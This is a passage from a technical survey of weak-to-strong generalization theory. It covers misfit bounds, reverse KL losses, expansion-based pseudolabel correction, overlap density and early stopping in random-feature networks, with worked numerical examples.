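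For neural networks, the result covers a frozen network with several trainable heads. Extending it to training that changes the whole network requires assuming that the averaged class still contains the target and that training finds the closest member of that class.

### Does reversing the loss help in practice?

Yao and colleagues also offer an intuition for reverse KL. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to any answer to which the teacher gives high probability, so the student spreads its probability over all of the teacher's likely answers. Reverse KL penalizes the student for giving high probability to answers that are unlikely under the teacher, so the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely answer and can avoid fitting noise elsewhere in the teacher's distribution.

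This intuition applies only where the student can't match the teacher's probabilities. On an input where it can, both losses are lowest when it copies them exactly. The experiments also used two-way choices between chatbot replies, so there were no minor alternatives for the student to ignore.

Even so, reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 combinations of GPT-2 models and datasets. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat standard cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. With larger Qwen2.5 models, the advantage of reverse KL was only 0.07 to 0.22 percentage points. When the researchers deliberately swapped 30% of the teacher's preferences, the advantage was much larger for one GPT-2 student, which scored 90.0% under reverse KL and 81.7% under forward KL. With 50% swapped, reverse KL did worse than forward KL, scoring 45.4% compared with 54.0%. Each of these noise results comes from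 a single run.

Reverse cross-entropy is different because it equals reverse KL plus the student's entropy. Minimizing it therefore favors confident answers, much like the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added. If the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.6, an unconstrained student minimizes this loss by giving yes a probability of 1.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues tested this by moving the teacher's labels towards 0.5 until they were a thousandth of their original distance from it. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy kept their high accuracy, while the accuracy of those trained with standard cross-entropy dropped rapidly. Reverse cross-entropy is therefore useful when the teacher's labels are correct but low in confidence, though it can make the student confidently wrong when those labels lean slightly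 towards the wrong class.

With labels at their normal strength, Xu and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy beat the standard version for all six pairs of models on a dataset about helpfulness, by up to 1.4 points, but for only one of six on a dataset about harmlessness, where it lost by up to 1.1 points. One or the other of two mixtures of the losses was best or tied for best in all 12 cases. The theoretical guarantee for the reverse direction didn't cover these students, because all their layers were trained.

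### Bounds that need no realizability

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, remove convexity and realizability altogether. They assume only that no probability falls below some small number $\gamma$. Then

$$\big|\,\text{KL}(f^*\|f_S) - \text{KL}(f^*\|f_T)\,\big| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\text{KL}(f_T\|f_S)}, \qquad C = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

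A student that stays close to its teacher can't be much better or worse than the teacher. Yao and colleagues emphasize the limit on improvement, because a student must disagree with its teacher to outperform it, and training minimizes that disagreement.

The constant makes the bound very loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, $C$ is about 650. Errors can't exceed $\log(1/\gamma)$, or 4.6, so the bound rules nothing out until the misfit falls below $\gamma^2/2$, which is 0.00005. The reverse-KL paper gives a version of the lower limit with a generally smaller constant. Without the realizability assumption, neither version shows whether the student is better or worse than its teacher. Since $f^*$ can be any probability function, the same limits also apply to the student's distance from a rival.

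The paper also covers calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. For each possible answer, Yao and colleagues average the difference between the model's stated probability and the actual frequency, and then add up the results. This calibration error lies between 0 and 2. They prove that the student's differs from the teacher's by at most

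$$2\sqrt{1 - e^{-\text{KL}(f_T\|f_S)}}$$

This bound has no large constant. With a misfit of 0.01, the two calibration errors can differ by at most 0.20. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will therefore be badly calibrated too. But 0.20 is still large compared with the calibration errors in the experiments. On the usual two-way scale, which halves these numbers, it is 0.10, more than twice the weakest GPT-2 model's calibration error of 0.042.

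To test the effect of closer imitation, Yao and colleagues trained students for more epochs (passes through the teacher's labels) on the harmlessness data. The students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the teacher's values. The accuracy of GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its family, eventually fell below its teacher's 90.95%. They attribute this to overfitting, which the upper bound allows.

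### The average teacher as the student's target

Xu and colleagues also assume neither convexity nor realizability, but they recover a guaranteed gain. They treat the teacher as one draw from all the teachers that different training data or random starting points could have produced, and average errors over those draws.

A teacher's expected squared error then has two parts. The squared bias is the error of the average teacher, whose answer to each question is the mean of all the teachers' answers. The variance is the mean squared distance between individual teachers' answers and that average. Suppose the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.2, so a teacher's expected error is 0.3. If the student gives exactly the average teacher's answers, whichever teacher labelled its data, it has the bias that all the teachers share but none of its own teacher's deviation from the average. Its error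 is therefore 0.1, and the misfit and the gain are both 0.2.

For squared loss, the exact relation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(f_S, f^*) = \mathbb{E}\,d(f_T, f^*) - \mathbb{E}\,d(f_S, f_T) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f_T - f_S)(f^* - f_S)\big]$$

Here $\bar f_T$ is the average teacher. Strictly, the average is only over the teachers that could have produced the given student, but this makes no difference in the example. When the student matches $\bar f_T$, the last term is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit. A similar result holds for other Bregman divergences, including KL.

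This argument assumes that the student can represent the average teacher and that training finds it, but not that the student can represent $f^*$. It therefore replaces realizability with a similar assumption about a different function. The true function $f^*$ is used only to score the two models, and any other fixed target would show the same gain, because a student that matches the average teacher is closer than its teacher to every fixed target by 0.2 in expectation. On this account, the student learns the teachers' consensus, whether or not it is correct.

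Xu and colleagues prove that a student trained by a single teacher finds the teachers' average in one simple setting, where the teacher is a linear function with random weights of variance $B$ and the student is a very large network with only its output layer trained. If the number of labels is a fraction $\gamma_2 < 1$ of the number of input dimensions, the misfit approaches $B(1-\gamma_2)$ and the last term in the formula approaches zero. With $B = 0.2$ and half as many labels as dimensions, the gain is 0.1. The setting is peculiar, though, because its assumptions imply that the teachers' average answers shrink to zero. Almost everything in a teacher's labels is therefore individual variation, and the student gains because it has too few labels to reproduce all of it. Using a larger student makes this gain more certain but doesn't increase it.

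The evidence for pretrained networks is experimental. Xu and colleagues trained several teachers on separate portions of the same data and averaged their predictions. Students that learned from the averaged labels had consistently lower losses than students of individual teachers, mainly because their variance was lower. But bias made up most of the students' loss, and larger students had lower losses mainly because their bias was lower. Approaching the average teacher can reduce a student's bias only to that teacher's level. Any further reduction must have another source, and pretraining is the obvious candidate. Xu and colleagues say that a fuller account would need to explain how pretraining shapes what a model tends to learn.

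A student with its own tendencies may differ from the average teacher in any direction. In the example, pretraining could move the student by exactly the size of the bias, either onto the intended target or the same distance in the opposite direction.

| Student's answers | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the average teacher | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Moved onto the intended target | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
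| Moved equally far the other way | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Both departures raise the misfit to 0.3, but in one case the student makes no errors and in the other it is worse than its teacher. The difference comes entirely from the last term of the formula, which depends on the direction of the intended target. Xu and colleagues bound that term by twice the product of the student's root-mean-square distances from the average teacher and from the truth. The distance from the truth is the student's error, so a supervisor would need true labels to calculate the bound.

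## How can a student correct labels that its teacher gets wrong?

The misfit theorems bound how much a student improves, but they don't explain how a student trained on wrong labels can correct some of them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) attributes this to the structure of the data. An input that the teacher labels wrongly often resembles many inputs that it labels correctly. A student that gives similar inputs the same label can't match the teacher on all of them, and it disagrees least when it uses the label that the teacher gave to most of them.

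### A teacher that knows two words

In Lang and colleagues' running example, the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. It gives no label if the two words occur equally often. Lang and colleagues call the labeled reviews covered and the rest uncovered.

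This teacher mislabels "It's incredible how dull this film is" every time. Much of the theory of noisy labels assumes that each label flips at random, which doesn't describe a teacher that always gives the same input the same label.

A student can improve on its teacher by making fewer errors on the covered reviews. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction, where a pseudolabel is a label that comes from a model or rule and may be wrong. The student can also do well on the uncovered reviews, an effect they call coverage expansion. An earlier bound by Fu and colleagues accounts for neither effect. If the teacher mislabels about 20% of the covered reviews in each class, that bound allows the student to mislabel about 64% of them, and it counts every uncovered review as an error.

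Whether the student improves depends on the kind of student. A student whose only input is which words a review contains can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on any other word. It then matches the teacher on every covered review but has learned nothing about the others. Lang and colleagues got a different result with a linear classifier that used the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

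### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

Their theory captures this difference with three definitions. Each input $x$ has a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$, a set of inputs that count as similar to it. A review's neighbourhood could be its fluent paraphrases, or all reviews within a certain distance of it in some representation. The theorems hold for any neighbourhoods that are symmetric, meaning that if $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$, then $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$.

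A classifier is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if it gives $x$ and a random neighbour of $x$ different answers with probability at most $\eta$. If $\eta = 0$, all the neighbours must get the same answer as $x$. The word-counting student isn't robust to paraphrase, because replacing "incredible" with "astonishing" changes its answer.

The third definition describes the data. Consider only the covered reviews whose true label is negative. Call a review good if the teacher labels it correctly and bad if it doesn't, and let $\alpha$ be the share of bad ones, which the theory assumes to be below one half. In general, a pair of sets $(A, B)$ satisfies $(c, q)$-expansion if every subset $U$ of $B$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of $B$ has

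$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

For pseudolabel correction, $B$ is the set of good reviews and $A$ is the set of bad ones. If $c$ is 0.8, the neighbours of any half of the good reviews must include more than 40% of the bad ones. Subsets too small to matter are exempt, and $q$ is the size cutoff.

Lang and colleagues require a subset to expand only if some student in the class could answer exactly the good reviews in it correctly and robustly. This restriction makes it possible to estimate expansion from a finite sample.

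### Why copying a mistake is costly

Suppose three negative reviews are paraphrases of one another. Two contain "horrible", and the teacher correctly labels them negative. The third contains "incredible", so the teacher labels it positive. A student that gives paraphrases the same label can copy this mistake only by labelling all three positive, but then it disagrees with the teacher on two reviews. If it labels all three negative, it disagrees on only one. Training rewards agreement with the teacher, so it favours labelling all three negative, which corrects the mistake.

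Theorem 4.1 turns this into a bound. Let the misfit now be the share of covered reviews in the class on which student and teacher give different answers, and let $\rho$ be the share on which the student isn't robust. Then

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{misfit} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

provided that $q < \tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$ and that the student disagrees with the teacher, or isn't robust, on at most a share $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of the reviews. Without expansion, all we could say is that the error is at most the misfit plus $\alpha$.

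The proof is short when the student is robust everywhere. Let $g$ be the share of good reviews that the student answers correctly, and $b$ the share of bad ones. When the student answers a good review correctly, it gives the same answer to that review's neighbours. Any bad review among them also comes from the negative class, so the student labels it correctly even though the teacher doesn't. By expansion, $b \ge cg$.

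The student disagrees with the teacher on every good review it gets wrong and on every bad review it gets right, so

$$\text{misfit} \ge (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha b, \qquad \text{error} = (1-\alpha)(1-g) + \alpha(1-b)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives an error of at most $\text{misfit} + \alpha(1-2b)$. The theorem's limit on disagreement ensures that $g$ is at least ¾, so $b$ is at least $\tfrac34 c$, and the bound follows.

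If the teacher errs on 20% of the class, then with $c = 1$ and a misfit of 0.2, the student errs on at most 10%. A larger misfit guarantees a larger gain in the squared-loss theorem, but here it weakens the guarantee. Even a student with no errors has a misfit of $\alpha$, which makes its bound $\alpha(2 - \tfrac32 c)$. This version of the bound can therefore show that a perfect student beats its teacher only if the expansion $c$ is greater than ⅔.

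Real classifiers usually give different answers to some neighbouring inputs, so Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that are robust on average. If a student gives different answers to 2% of random pairs of neighbours, it can fail to be 0.1-robust on at most 20% of inputs. This version requires the data to satisfy a stricter condition, robust expansion, under which the neighbourhoods stay large even after removing any small share $\eta$ of the connections.

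Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell analysed in 1998, meets the conditions perfectly. Each input has two parts. The teacher sees only one part and the student sees only the other. The parts are independent once the true label is known, so the teacher's mistakes have no pattern that the student could learn. If inputs that share the student's part count as neighbours, the student is robust by construction and $c$ is 1. A tighter version of the bound gives a student error of $(\text{misfit} - \alpha)/(1 - 2\alpha)$, which is 0.1 when the teacher's error $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the misfit is 0.26.

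### Reviews that the teacher never labelled

A similar argument covers the reviews with neither word. Suppose a robust student is wrong about an uncovered negative review. It is then also wrong about that review's good neighbours, where the teacher is right, so it disagrees with the teacher there. If it is right about the uncovered review, it is right about the bad neighbours, where it also disagrees with the teacher. Let $u$ be the student's error on the uncovered reviews, and suppose that they expand to the good and the bad reviews at the same rate $c$. Then

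$$\text{misfit} \ge c(1-\alpha)\,u + c\,\alpha(1-u)$$

which rearranges to

$$u \le \frac{\text{misfit} - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}$$

This holds if the sets involved are larger than $q$. With the numbers from the co-training example, $u$ is at most 0.1. If we assume only that uncovered reviews expand to good ones, the limit on $u$ rises to 0.26/0.8, or about 0.33.

### Measuring expansion on film reviews

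Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the IMDb dataset of film reviews. The teacher was the two-word rule, the student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, and neighbours were paraphrases. To turn a covered review into an uncovered neighbour, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite it with both words blocked. To turn a mislabelled review into a correctly labelled neighbour, they did the same, then had GPT-4 rewrite one sentence of the paraphrase to include the correct word.

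Finding the subset with the worst expansion is intractable. The estimate therefore comes from retraining the student on many samples, computing the ratio for the subset that each student produced, and keeping the smallest. This search can miss subsets with worse expansion. The error columns below give the worst of five training runs.

| True label | Teacher's error | Expansion $c$ | Misfit | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
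|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the bound predicted that the student would correct some of the teacher's errors, and the student made fewer than half as many errors as the teacher. For positive reviews, the bound was higher than the teacher's error, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher. On uncovered reviews, the student's error was 0.16 for negative reviews, where the bound was 0.37, and 0.29 for positive reviews, where the bound was 0.33.

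An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues requires more expansion, and in the opposite direction, from bad reviews to good ones. It doesn't apply to the positive reviews, because their measured expansion was 0.32 and the theorem requires more than 0.49.

The evidence is encouraging but comes from one dataset and one teacher. The reported bounds also match the formulas with the non-robust share $\rho$ set to zero, so they describe a perfectly robust student. The measurement requires true labels, both to sort the reviews into good and bad and to tell GPT-4 which word to insert, so a supervisor with only the teacher's labels couldn't carry it out.

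*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) tests the correction bound in a very different setting, a network that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The student made fewer errors than the automatic labels it learned from. The bound, calculated from measured expansion, was 0.32, so it held but was nearly twice the student's actual error of 0.17. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the same theory to argue that its method helps by lowering the teacher's error rate $\alpha$ while keeping the data similar.

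### Points that contain both an easy and a hard pattern

It isn't obvious what kind of data has the expansion property. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that the important inputs contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a hard pattern that only the student can use. The teacher labels these inputs correctly using the easy pattern. The student learns the hard pattern from those labels and can then apply it to inputs where the easy pattern is missing.

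They sort inputs into easy-only points, hard-only points and overlap points, which contain both patterns. The overlap density is the share of overlap points in the data. (Inputs with neither pattern also exist, but the model largely ignores them.) There are three main assumptions:

- **A1.** Each input splits into easy and hard features, $x = [x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$. A hard-only point has $x_{\text{easy}} = 0$ and an easy-only point has $x_{\text{hard}} = 0$.
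- **A2.** The teacher has no access to the hard features, so its answer stays the same if they are set to zero.
- **A3.** The teacher's error rate on easy-only and overlap points, $\varepsilon_1$, is much lower than its error rate on hard-only points, $\varepsilon_2$.

The teacher's labels on hard-only points are therefore too noisy to teach the student much, and easy-only points carry no information about the hard pattern. The student has to learn the hard pattern from overlap points. If 100 of 10,000 training examples are overlap points, the student has about 100 useful examples for learning the hard pattern.

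Their Theorem 4.1 applies the expansion argument to these groups. It assumes that correctly labelled overlap points expand, at rate $c$, to the hard-only points of the same class that the teacher labels wrongly. Then

$$\text{error}_{\text{hard}} \le \text{misfit}_{\text{hard}} + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - \text{misfit}_{\text{overlap}} - \rho)$$

The error and the first misfit are measured on hard-only points. The second misfit and $\rho$, the share of points where the student isn't robust, are measured on correctly labelled overlap points. As in the earlier theorem, the student must also agree with the teacher and be robust on enough overlap points.

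Suppose the teacher guesses on hard-only points, so that $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.5, and a student with no errors agrees with the teacher on all the overlap points. The student's misfit on hard-only points is also 0.5. If the student is fully robust, the bound is $1 - c$. This is zero when $c = 1$, but when $c = 0.5$ it is 0.5, which is no better than the teacher's error.

If an overlap point and a hard-only point are neighbours because they share the hard pattern, a robust student must give both the same answer, even though only the overlap point has the easy pattern. To do that, the student must already be using the hard pattern.

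The bound depends on how well overlap points connect to hard-only points, not on overlap density. The claim that more overlap points help rests on experiments and on the less formal argument about useful examples.

### Finding the overlap points

Nobody can tell directly which inputs contain both patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate this in two steps. The first step uses the teacher's confidence, which should be lowest when the easy pattern is missing, so they count inputs below a confidence threshold as hard-only. They set the threshold with an algorithm that detects abrupt changes in the sorted confidence scores.

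The method then compares each remaining input with the hard-only points. Overlap points should resemble hard-only points more than easy-only points do, because they share the hard features. Each input's score is its greatest similarity to any hard-only point, and a second threshold separates overlap from easy-only points. In theory the similarity is the absolute value of an inner product, but the experiments with neural networks used the cosine similarity between last-layer activations, which worked better in practice. For data drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, the method provably becomes less reliable as the noise and the number of features increase.

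The method can also guide the choice between sources of unlabelled data. An algorithm samples from each source, estimates its overlap density, and increasingly favours the source with the highest estimate while still occasionally trying the others. With two sources whose detected overlap shares were 90% and 10%, this produced better students than random sampling on some datasets, such as Amazon product reviews, but not on all.

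### Does more overlap make better students?

In their main experiment, Shin and colleagues used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion as the student, training only a final linear layer of the student. For each of 19 language datasets, they built training sets of a fixed size in which the share of detected overlap points ranged from 0 to 100%. They did the same on nine datasets where the teacher combined several simple rules and the student was a small neural network.

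Students generally improved as the overlap share rose. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes. When overlap points are scarce or their detection is too noisy, the student does worse than its teacher. With a moderate number, it matches or slightly beats the teacher, and with many, it approaches the accuracy of a student trained on true labels.

The method classified about 3,850 of 5,000 Amazon reviews as overlap points, but only about 660 of 5,000 examples from PAWS, a dataset of near-identical sentence pairs. Because every mixture within a dataset had to be the same size, PAWS students trained on about 660 examples.

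Cleaner labels might also explain the trend, even if hard patterns played no part. In the Anthropic dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, the method classified about 1,980 points as overlap, 2,730 as hard-only and 300 as easy-only, so the teacher had low confidence on about 90% of the non-overlap examples. Raising the overlap share from 0 to 100% mostly replaced low-confidence examples with ones the teacher was surer about. Uzunoğlu and colleagues got large improvements just by discarding unreliable labels.

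The synthetic experiments help separate these explanations. Shin and colleagues generated inputs with 20 easy and 20 hard features, and hid the hard ones from the teacher. Adding overlap points improved the student mainly on hard-only test points, as the theory predicts. Adding easy-only points, which also have reliable labels, didn't improve the student on those test points. Adding hard-only points didn't help either, because their labels were too noisy. In a further test, they mixed easy-only points in with the overlap points. Once the easy-only points made up 30% or more of the mix, the student relied too heavily on the easy features and its accuracy fell considerably.

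The rule-based experiments were repeated with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, as the student. The trend was noisier but still present, even when a neural network had picked out the overlap points. This suggests that overlap is at least partly a property of the data and not just of one model's representation.

### What if there are two hard patterns?

The synthetic data contained only one hard pattern, the intended one. Suppose instead that each input contains two hard patterns, one that gives the intended label and one that gives the label under a rival target. On every overlap point the two patterns agree with each other and with the easy pattern, so the teacher's correct labels fit both equally well. On hard-only points the teacher's labels are guesses, so they match each pattern about half the time. More overlap points wouldn't distinguish the patterns, so which one the student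 learns depends on its own inductive biases.

Now take 1,000 hard-only test points, 500 positive and 500 negative under the intended target. The two patterns agree on 800 of them and differ on 200, with 100 in each class. A student that has learned the rival pattern gives these results:

| Hard-only test points | Number | Teacher's errors | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns agree | 800 | about 400 | 0 |
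| Patterns differ | 200 | about 100 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | about 500 | 200 |

The student mislabels 20% of the points, and its teacher mislabels about 50%. If a student trained on true labels would label every point correctly, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. But the student is wrong on every point where the targets differ, and a teacher that guesses does better on those points.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions fail on those 200 points however we define the neighbourhoods. The student is right about every overlap point but wrong about these 200. If one of the 200 has an overlap neighbour with the same intended label, the student must answer the two differently, so it isn't robust there. If the point has no such neighbour, expansion fails to reach it.

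The theorem can still guarantee an overall gain. The student agrees with the teacher on all overlap points and on half the hard-only points, so the bound is $1 - c(1-\rho)$. The bound's value depends on which points count as neighbours.

| An overlap point and a hard-only point are neighbours if they share | Neighbours allowed a different answer | $\rho$ | $c$ | Bound on student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
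| the intended pattern | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the intended pattern | up to 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| the rival pattern | none | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first row, each positive overlap point is a neighbour of all 500 positive hard-only points. The student labels 100 of those points negative, so it isn't robust at any overlap point and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The second row allows the student to give up to 20% of a point's neighbours a different answer. The student now counts as robust, but expansion must still hold after removing any 20% of the connections. The teacher mislabels about 250 of the 500 positive points. Cutting off 100 of these leaves 150, so $c$ is 150/250, or 0.6.

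In the third row, the neighbourhoods follow the rival pattern and the student is perfectly robust. About 50 of the 250 mislabelled positive points have a negative rival pattern, so they have no positive overlap neighbours. This makes $c$ 0.8 and the bound 0.2, which equals the student's error.

In the last two rows, the theorem correctly guarantees that the student beats its teacher, even though the student is wrong on all 200 points where the targets differ. If we scored the same student against the rival target and kept the rival neighbourhoods, $c$ would be 1 and the bound would be zero.

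So the assumption about the target comes from robustness and expansion together. To get the full correction that the theory promises, the student must treat inputs as similar whenever the intended labelling does. The original proof uses this assumption at the step where two neighbours share a true label because they come from the same class. The intended target defines the classes, but the proof would also work with classes defined by any other target, provided that the data expanded within them and the student was robust.

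### Neighbourhoods chosen in advance

Lang and colleagues suggest that developers could look for neighbourhoods and a student class that expand together, then train the student to fit the teacher's labels while being as robust as possible on those neighbourhoods. *DC-W2S* (2026), one later paper that moves in this direction, trains models that score individual steps of biological reasoning. Its robust loss varies a step within its neighbourhood but keeps the step's label fixed, which assumes that neighbouring steps deserve the same label. A theorem in the paper shows that this robustness adds no complexity penalty to a standard bound on test error.

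*COSMOS* (2026) makes a related assumption in federated learning, where many clients help train a shared server model without handing over their data. The server learns from the clients' pseudolabels. To prove that this works, the paper assumes that inputs of the same class are well connected through a chosen set of transformations and that pseudolabel errors aren't too common.

A developer can have some influence over what the student learns by choosing the neighbourhoods, but natural choices may not distinguish between targets. Suppose the intended target is whether a review recommends the film, and the rival is whether it praises the acting. A good paraphrase preserves both, so a student that has learned the rival can be perfectly robust to paraphrase. Training it to be more robust wouldn't correct its label for a review that praises the acting but advises against seeing the film. To correct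 that label, the neighbourhoods would have to connect this review to others that advise against the film and criticise the acting. To group these reviews together, someone would have to know the intended label in cases where the teacher's labels are only guesses.

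## Can a student with no pretrained knowledge outperform its teacher?

The expansion theory requires the student to already give similar inputs the same label, which in practice usually comes from pretraining. But a student can outperform its teacher without any pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for very simple networks in which the student's only advantage is its size. The student improves on the teacher because its training stops early.

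### A narrow teacher and a wide student

The networks have two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed function, the activation. The weights in these sums are random, and training never changes them. Training adjusts only the second layer, which puts a weight $w_i$ on each unit's output and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(\langle u_i, x\rangle)$$

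In this random-feature model, the teacher has few units and the student has many more, infinitely many in the proofs. Both draw their units from the same distribution, so neither has features designed for the task.

The teacher trains on unlimited true labels until it reaches the lowest error its units allow, so all its remaining error comes from having too few units. The student starts with every output weight at zero and trains on unlimited inputs labelled by the teacher. Let $E_T$ and $E_S$ be the mean squared errors of the teacher and student, scaled so that always outputting zero gives an error of 1.

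The student can represent the teacher's function, so it would copy the teacher exactly if trained to convergence. It can outperform the teacher only if training stops earlier.

### Fast and slow directions

Any function the student can learn is a sum of independent components, which we can picture as directions. If the activation is linear, the directions are the input coordinates. If the units are ReLUs, which output zero when their summed input is negative, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the directions are spherical harmonics, a standard family of polynomials sorted by degree.

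Each direction $e_k$ has a rate $\lambda_k$, which measures how strongly the random features vary along it. If the teacher puts weight $a_k$ on that direction, and the student trains in very small steps, the student's function after time $t$ is

$$f_t = \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) a_k\, e_k$$

Every component starts at zero and approaches the teacher's value, quickly where $\lambda_k$ is large and slowly where it is small.

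Suppose the student learns in two directions, at rates 1 and 0.01. Let $(a, b)$ be the function with weight $a$ on the fast direction and $b$ on the slow one. A function's error is the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the target's. If the target is $(1, 0)$ and the teacher is $(1, 0.5)$, the teacher's error is 0.25, all of it in the slow direction. By time 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the teacher's first component but only 4.9% of its second, which puts it at $(0.993, 0.024)$ with an error of about 0.0006.

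The second component was slow to learn, so the student left it out. Nothing in the training identified it as a mistake, and with enough time the student would have learned it too.

So early stopping helps when the teacher's errors lie mostly in slow directions. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a narrow random teacher makes this kind of error in the models they study. A random unit responds to many directions at once, so a teacher with few units can't reproduce the target's components without adding others. If the target uses only fast directions, anything the teacher adds in the slow ones is error.

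### The main theorem and its rates

Their main theorem assumes that the target uses only the $K$ fastest directions. Choose a cutoff $S \ge K$ and count every direction beyond it as slow. From the teacher's units, one can calculate a number $\kappa_S$ between 0 and 1 such that at least this share of the teacher's error lies in the slow directions. If the student stops at time $T$, then

$$E_S \;\le\; \left(1 - (1 - \lambda_{S+1}^2 T^2)\,\kappa_S\right) E_T + \frac{e^{-\lambda_K T}}{2 - e^{-\lambda_K T}}$$

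The first term is the part of the teacher's error that the student may still inherit. The second allows for any part of the target the student hasn't learned yet. Training must last long enough for the student to learn the slowest direction the target uses, but not long enough for it to learn the directions beyond the cutoff. Both are possible only if there is a large gap between the two rates. The theorem also requires the teacher to have enough different units to tell the first $K$ directions apart.

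A small example shows how tight the bound can be. The teacher has a single unit, which computes $(1, 0.5)$, so it can learn only multiples of that function. The multiple closest to the target $(1, 0)$ is $(0.8, 0.4)$, with an error of 0.2, and $\kappa_S$ is 0.8. At time 5 the theorem limits the student's error to 0.044, and the actual error is 0.043.

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues consider targets that are even polynomials of degree at most $k$, possibly with a linear part. The number of teacher units, $M$, must be at least of order $d^{2k}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If the student's training stops at a suitable time, its error is at most the teacher's error times a factor that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, ignoring logarithms. The performance gap recovered therefore approaches 1 as the teacher grows.

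They point out that the performance gap recovered is too coarse a measure here, because it doesn't show how small the student's error is for a given teacher's error. To find that out, they also need a lower limit on the teacher's error. They get one by assuming Gaussian universality, which means that the errors would stay the same if the features' components were normally distributed. With more than 200 inputs, this gives

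$$E_S = \tilde O\!\left(E_T^{1.49}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For linear networks they prove a quadratic improvement without this assumption. In that result, $k$ input coordinates have variance 1, all the others have much smaller variances, and the target uses only the first $k$. The student's error is then at most of order $kE_T^2$, again up to logarithms.

In both results, the teacher's error approaches zero as the networks grow. In another theorem, the teacher's error stays constant and the student's error satisfies $E_S \le 100E_T^2$, but this guarantees an improvement only when the teacher's error is below 0.01.

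In simulations with ReLU networks, students with 16,384 units learned a linear target from teachers with 16 to 256 units. As predicted, the students had a large advantage over their teachers at the best stopping time, but it disappeared with further training.

### How far ahead the student can get

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no student of this kind can do much better than a quadratic improvement. The proof requires that neither model could fit its own training labels better by scaling all its answers towards zero. They call this shrinking-optimality. Gradient flow (training in very small steps) that starts from zero always satisfies it, whatever the features and the stopping time. If the teacher satisfies it for the true labels and the student for the teacher's labels, then

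$$E_S \;\ge\; \tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3E_T} - \sqrt{1-E_T}\right)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac34 E_T^2$$

The bound can be explained geometrically by again treating functions as points, with the zero function at the origin. A model is shrinking-optimal exactly when it lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the function that supplied its labels. So the teacher lies in the ball between the origin and the target, and the student lies in a smaller ball between the origin and the teacher. The bound is the squared distance from the target to the nearest point this smaller ball can reach.

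| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student error | Largest share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |

The student's error can therefore approach zero only if the teacher's does, so a teacher that is barely better than always answering zero can't produce an excellent student.

The student can't correct the single-unit teacher's error in the fast direction. The teacher gives that direction a weight of 0.8, but the target weight is 1. The student's weight starts at zero and moves towards the teacher's, so it ends up at least 0.2 short of the target, however well the student filters out the slow direction. The student's error is 0.043, not far above the lower limit of 0.034 for a teacher error of 0.2.

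The earlier teacher, $(1, 0.5)$, isn't shrinking-optimal, because multiplying all its answers by 0.8 would cut its error from 0.25 to 0.2. This is why its student's error could reach 0.0006, below the limit of about 0.05 for the student of a shrinking-optimal teacher with the same original error.

Even in a chain of students, each trained on the one before, error has a lower limit. That limit is $(1 - \sqrt{1 - E_T})^2$, where $E_T$ is the first teacher's error, so if $E_T$ is 0.9, no student in the chain can get below about 0.47.

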